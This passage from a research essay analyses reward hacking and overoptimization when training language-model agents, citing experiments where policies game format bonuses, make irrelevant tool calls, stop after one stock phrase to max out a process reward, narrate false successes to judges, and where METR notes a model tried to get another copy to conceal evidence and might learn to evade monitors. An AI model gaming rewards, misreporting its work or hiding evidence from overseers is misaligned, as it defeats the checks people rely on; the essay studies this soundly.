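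The ratios below are rough judgements based on this evidence, and other readers could reasonably choose different ones.

| Signal in a released model | Ratio for an exploited learned reward | Ratio for an exploited verifier | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or more formatted answers | 1.2 | 1 | Product choices |
| Stock words and phrases | 1.5 | 1 | Training on other models' outputs |
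| Sycophancy | 1.5 | 1 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| A lower score after an update | 1.1 | 1.1 | A different base model or a changed test |
| Approval up, other measures down | 3 | 1 | Choosing the version that voters like |
| Cheating in coding evaluations | 1 | 3 | Prompts and greater skill |

Even a ratio of 3 would take a prior of 30% only to 56%.

### What a clean model hides

Finding no faults in a released model is even weaker evidence about its training than finding some, because early stopping keeps a decline in quality from reaching the public. Someone given only the best unpenalized checkpoint from Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs would have found a decent counsellor, with no sign that a better reward would have produced a stronger one.

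Suppose a visible fault appears in 10% of released models that were limited by their rewards and in 5% of the others, which gives the ratio of 2 used earlier. Seeing the fault raises the estimated probability that a model was limited by its rewards from 30% to 46%. The fault is absent from 90% of the first group and 95% of the second, so not seeing it lowers the estimate only from 30% to 29%. Developers also patch symptoms after training. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins would have hidden that symptom from a tester without changing what the model had learned.

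A clean record on misbehaviour could even be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were overt, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A drop in cheating could therefore come from a repaired reward or from a policy that had learned what monitors catch, and tests of the finished model can't always distinguish the two.

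### Tests that would move the estimate further

Comparing a model before and after each stage of training rules out most other explanations for its behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open families that allow this. OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 both include checkpoints from each stage. Apertus 1.5 applies reinforcement learning before DPO and OLMo 2 applies it after, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its position. Olmo 3 has three lines of post-training from one base model, one of which uses reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. A habit that appears in the chat line but not in that one probably came from fine-tuning or preference data.

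Few developers publish this much, as *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) points out, and the models for which they do are small. Researchers can also check for contaminated pretraining text by comparing base models of different ages. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) does this with Pythia and OLMo to see whether models that describe themselves as AI learned to do so from newer text.

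Outsiders could test for overoptimization more directly if developers released the reward model along with the policy. They could write pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect habit, then have both the reward model and independent judges score them. If the reward model scores the answers with the habit higher, the judges don't, and the habit spread during the training stage that used this reward model, few explanations other than overoptimization remain. Rufus-Air's reward model is public, so anyone could run this test on it. The leading laboratories don't appear to release theirs.

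Outside evaluators can see more than the public. For its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR had the final model, a version without safeguards, raw chains of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. In its report on the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that there were no risk-critical changes to "training incentives". METR did both evaluations under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review. It says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. It adds that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

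Training curves would be the strongest evidence that a model exploited its reward. The most useful plot would show the training reward and an independent quality score against KL distance, and would continue past the released checkpoint. Suppose that the reward keeps rising while independent quality falls in 80% of runs with an exploited reward, and in 5% of other runs because of noise or an unstable algorithm. Seeing that pattern would raise the probability that the reward was exploited from 30% to 87%. An auditor could check such a plot even if the laboratory never published it.

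## Learned rewards in long, open-ended agent tasks

An auditor who compares training reward with quality needs someone to judge the quality independently. Judging a chat answer takes a few minutes. But a language model working as an agent, which plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search, may make a hundred tool calls and produce a report that would take an expert a day to check. Such work is hard to reward with either a program or a judge.

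### Why long tasks strain both kinds of reward

Some long tasks end in a state that a program can inspect, such as a booking in a database or code that passes its tests. An agent's report on which suppliers a manufacturer should replace is harder to check. A program can confirm that its links open, but the company may not learn for years whether the recommendation was right.

Even a good test gives little information about a long task, because the agent gets one reward for its whole trajectory (its actions and their results, in order). Training therefore reinforces useful and pointless searches together. Each reward also takes a lot of compute. In the coding-agent stage of the Rufus-Air recipe, every reward required a sandbox and a test run after tens to hundreds of tool calls, and Chang and colleagues ran out of compute before training converged.

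A judge needs no test suite, but it can rarely read every trajectory in full. In Rufus-Air's search stage, a trajectory could use up to 128,000 tokens and each step had 512 trajectories, so a judge that read them in full would process up to 65 million tokens per step. Reading the full record can also mislead the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that authenticate the user, explain their plan and end with a polished confirmation, even though the booking failed. A judge that relies on the agent's narration will count this as a success.

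Language model judges do badly at scoring research reports one at a time. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, collected reports from 19 families of agents and models and grouped those that answered the same question and were similar in length and fairly close in quality. Shown two reports together, GPT-4.1 picked the better one 91.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 80.0%. The best reward model reached 68.1%. When DeepSeek-V3 scored each report separately, its accuracy fell to 50.6%, partly because the judges gave most reports an 80 or an 85 and a tie counts as an error. The correct answers came from other language models' rubric scores, and people removed the cases they completely disagreed with, so the test partly measures agreement between models.

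This matters for training because GRPO usually needs a separate score for every trajectory. A judge could instead compare all 16 attempts at a question, but most of the judges could not reliably rank even four reports. The best judge got the full order right in 61% of cases.

More detailed criteria help a judge that scores one report at a time. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a judge that scores each criterion separately from 0 to 4. The judge is given supporting evidence for each factual criterion, so it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. But a fault that no criterion mentions still doesn't lower the agent's score, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a stronger judge doesn't fix this.

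No published experiment appears to train an agent for a long time against a judge of full research reports while independent experts grade the same reports. The closest measurement is in *Rubric Dropout*, where a stronger judge's scores for small models' answers to research questions fell 16 to 22 points from their peak.

### The search agent in Rufus-Air

Rufus-Air's search agent answers factual questions that require several linked searches. It can search the web, read pages and run Python, with up to 100 tool calls per question. Each question has a known answer, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, compares the agent's final answer with it and scores it from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Checking an answer against a known one is a fairly easy job for a learned reward, but this training stage still ran into trouble.

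Chang and colleagues began with 36,614 questions. The policy attempted each one eight times without tools, and they removed the roughly one quarter that it got right at least once, because training on those would reward guessing. The policy then attempted the rest eight times with tools, and they kept the about 2,200 questions it solved between one and three times.

An early version of the reward gave a bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using any tools, so the team removed it. In the final version, an answer earns a positive reward only if the agent has made at least two successful tool calls. Malformed calls cut the reward by up to half, and using up the budget without answering carries a penalty of 0.1.

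The tool-call rule checks that the calls ran, but not that the answer depended on them. An agent that remembers the answer can make two irrelevant searches and receive full reward. Filtering reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, since a question that the policy can answer from memory 5% of the time has a 66% chance of surviving eight attempts. Chang and colleagues look for such cases by reading trajectories, but do not change the reward. To prevent them, the reward would have to assess whether the evidence led to the answer, which is harder to judge than whether the answer is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same weakness in outcome checks generally, which give the same reward to a reasoned answer and a guess.

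The other difficulty was noise. The judge didn't always give the same answer the same score twice, and the usual form of GRPO magnified the differences. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If k of the G attempts succeed and the others fail, each success ends up with

√((G − k)(G − 1) / (kG))

The size of the gap between success and failure has cancelled out.

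| Rewards for 16 attempts | Top reward minus the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One scores 1.0, the rest 0 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| One scores 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.09 | 3.75 |
| Eight score 1.0, eight score 0 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If training divides rewards by their spread within each group of 16 answers, a stray 0.1 from the judge in a group of wrong answers reinforces that answer as strongly as the only correct answer to another question. Groups with no correct answers were common because Chang and colleagues had chosen questions that the policy seldom solved, so they only subtracted the group's average reward. In two otherwise identical runs, the one without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7).

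A learned reward can hold back training through random error alone. In the run that did worse, the policy hadn't exploited anything, and changing the algorithm recovered about six points without improving the judge.

Over the 40 steps, the reward and the pass rate on held-out questions rose together. The finished agent was then tested on three benchmarks, using a search engine it had not trained with, and graded by a stronger, separate judge. The agent's scores rose by 3.0 points on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and by 5.4 and 3.4 points on the other two. These results show no sign of overoptimization, but the run covered only about 20,000 trajectories on questions with known answers.

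### Rewards for intermediate steps

If each step had its own reward, training could distinguish useful searches from pointless ones. Process reward models are learned models that score each step of a solution. They are easy to exploit in mathematics, where researchers have studied them most closely.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics problems, using the score from one of two process reward models as the only reward. Skywork's model estimates at each step whether the solution will succeed, and its last estimate serves as the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the policy's accuracy never exceeded 4%. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score serves as the reward, so every further step risks lowering it. This reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and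 accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop.

To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but better mathematics can't explain most of it, since accuracy stayed near zero.

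The problems were far too hard for this policy, which solved almost none of them at any stage. The experiment therefore shows that a process reward can rise without any progress, but it is weaker evidence about a policy that can already do part of the task. It also shows that a reward model can pass a safety check and still fail in training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that raised the score of flawed solutions. They found strings that raised the small Skywork model's score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. They found none that worked on the Qwen model, but it still failed completely in training.

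In agent tasks, a step reward can take into account what happened after the step. The judge in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) grades each turn several times after seeing the environment's response, such as an error message. The method adds the average of those grades to the outcome reward, so every turn gets its own reward. The paper reports that this helps on long tasks, and cites earlier work in which combining step and outcome rewards consistently beat outcome rewards alone for agents that operate computer interfaces, play text games and write code. The environment's response and the final outcome are both harder to fake than a line of reasoning, which may explain why the results are so much better than Tiwari and colleagues'.

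There is less evidence for search. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that earlier process rewards for search agents had not been evaluated on tasks like BrowseComp, which take dozens of steps and where credit for individual steps should matter most.

Developers can also reward steps by rule, but agents can exploit these rules in the same way as Rufus-Air's format bonus. *Seg-ReSearch* (2026), which trains a model to search the web while outlining objects in images, warns that a fixed reward for every correctly formatted step can lead to endless, meaningless searches. It therefore gives a smaller bonus for each additional step, so that the total approaches a ceiling. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses its step rules only to subtract reward, for example when the agent runs the same command three times in a row or issues a command that just waits. An agent can't earn reward from such rules by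 adding steps, but it also can't learn from them which steps are good.

### The argument that learned rewards will become the bottleneck

The case for expecting learned rewards to limit the next generation of agents has five premises:

1. Programs can already reward much of mathematics and coding, so more of the remaining gains lie in long, open-ended work.
2. No program can fully check that work, so developers have to use learned rewards.
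3. Learned rewards have errors, and a policy that trains against them for long enough will exploit them.
4. Correcting the errors costs more as tasks get longer and as policies come to know more than their judges.
5. Compute and base models improve faster than judges do.

If all five are true, learned rewards will become the binding constraint on agents.

The experiments on reward models and rubric judges support the third premise well, at least for small policies. The second premise is too strong, because many long tasks produce results that a program can inspect, and others, like Rufus-Air's search questions, have a known answer that makes judging much easier.

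The fifth premise has the least evidence. Long tasks use so much compute per reward that a developer may run out before the policy has found the judge's errors. Rufus-Air's search stage used about a fifth as many attempts as its RLHF stage, and its coding-agent stage, which used tests as the reward, stopped for lack of compute. A leading laboratory has far more compute than the Rufus-Air team, so it would reach the judge's limits sooner, but no published run shows where those limits are.

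### Do judges keep up with the policies they grade?

One reply is that each new generation of models also supplies better judges, so a laboratory could train its next model against its current one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested nearly this arrangement in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained on hard mathematics problems a policy about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

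The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and reached 72.6%, so a policy can learn to outperform the judge that trains it, presumably because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Then the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the policy began exploiting it sooner.

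Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem with debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for many more steps. That stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, and the researchers had to limit them to at most 150 words. That may be enough to point out a mistake in a mathematical solution, but it leaves little room to criticize a long report.

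The reply works best if exploitation depends on how good the judge is. If it depends instead on how far the policy is ahead of the judge, better judges only help when they improve faster than policies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tries to separate the two possibilities by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against eight different judges. In one comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced a judge 6.3 times its size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy faced one 4.9 times its size. The first judge had the larger relative advantage but was less accurate. By about step 26, it was accepting half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, while the second judge reached that point by about step 90.

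Across all 12 pairings, less accurate judges were fooled more thoroughly (a rank correlation of −0.69). But with so few pairings, and only one judge smaller than the policy it graded, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of a judge's accuracy from that of its lead over the policy. Size alone did not reliably predict how easily a judge was fooled either. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that a judge first rejected but later accepted ranged from 37% for a Qwen model to 85% for an OLMo model.

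A judge must be accurate on the tasks used in training, and those get harder as policies improve. A judge that is excellent at school mathematics may be poor at supplier reports. In the report benchmark, some judges marked true facts as invented because they didn't know them, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge must be at least as capable as the model that wrote the report. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate held up best. Better judges will therefore probably delay exploitation, but there is too little evidence to say whether they will delay it until something else limits training.

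### Building environments and dividing the work

Another reply is that models can generate many verifiable tasks. *SearchArt* (2026) trains search agents on synthetic questions with verified answers, which developers can produce without experts. Producing enough useful questions is difficult, however, since Rufus-Air's filters kept only about 6% of them. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between training and held-out reward with the answer checker than with the judge, so a policy trained on verifiable tasks may need a wide variety of them to avoid overfitting.

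A more serious doubt is whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Synthetic search questions teach an agent to find known facts, but the supplier question requires it to decide which facts matter, and has no answer key. Generated environments can also leak their answers, as the coding environments did. If the skills do carry over, developers may need a judge only for a short final stage, as in Rufus-Air's order of training stages. None of the published results settles this, because Rufus-Air's search agent was trained and tested on questions with short answers.

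Long tasks can also be split into parts that are easier to check. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores an agent's intermediate results by whether they meet the task's explicit conditions and whether the recorded evidence supports them. A checker like this could compare each price quoted in the supplier report with the page it came from. This would catch invented details, which readers often miss.

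A report can be accurate in every part and still give bad advice. If the agent recommends a cheap supplier without checking whether it is close to bankruptcy, a judge has no false claim to find. Someone has to decide which parts a good report needs, and that list can leave out something important, like any other rubric. Splitting the work into parts moves errors from the facts to the plan, where there are fewer of them but a judge has less to check them against.

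### What each side should expect to see

An experiment could test the bottleneck argument on questions like those in Rufus-Air's search stage. One agent would train with a judge that sees the correct answer, and another would train on the same questions with the same judge, but without the answer. The difference in final accuracy would measure how much accuracy an agent loses when the judge can't check against the correct answer. In Kenton and colleagues' results, this loss was 4.7 points for hard mathematics at the best checkpoint, and it was larger at later checkpoints.

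If learned rewards are becoming the bottleneck, that difference should be larger for questions that take 100 tool calls than for those that take ten. It should also grow with each generation when the previous model is the judge. Labs would then spend a growing share of their budgets on experts who check whole trajectories, and agents would improve faster at finding facts than at writing reports that experts trust.

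If the replies are right, the difference should stay about the same or shrink as judges improve, and agents trained mostly on generated tasks should write better reports with little extra training on report writing. Blind expert ratings would have to show this.
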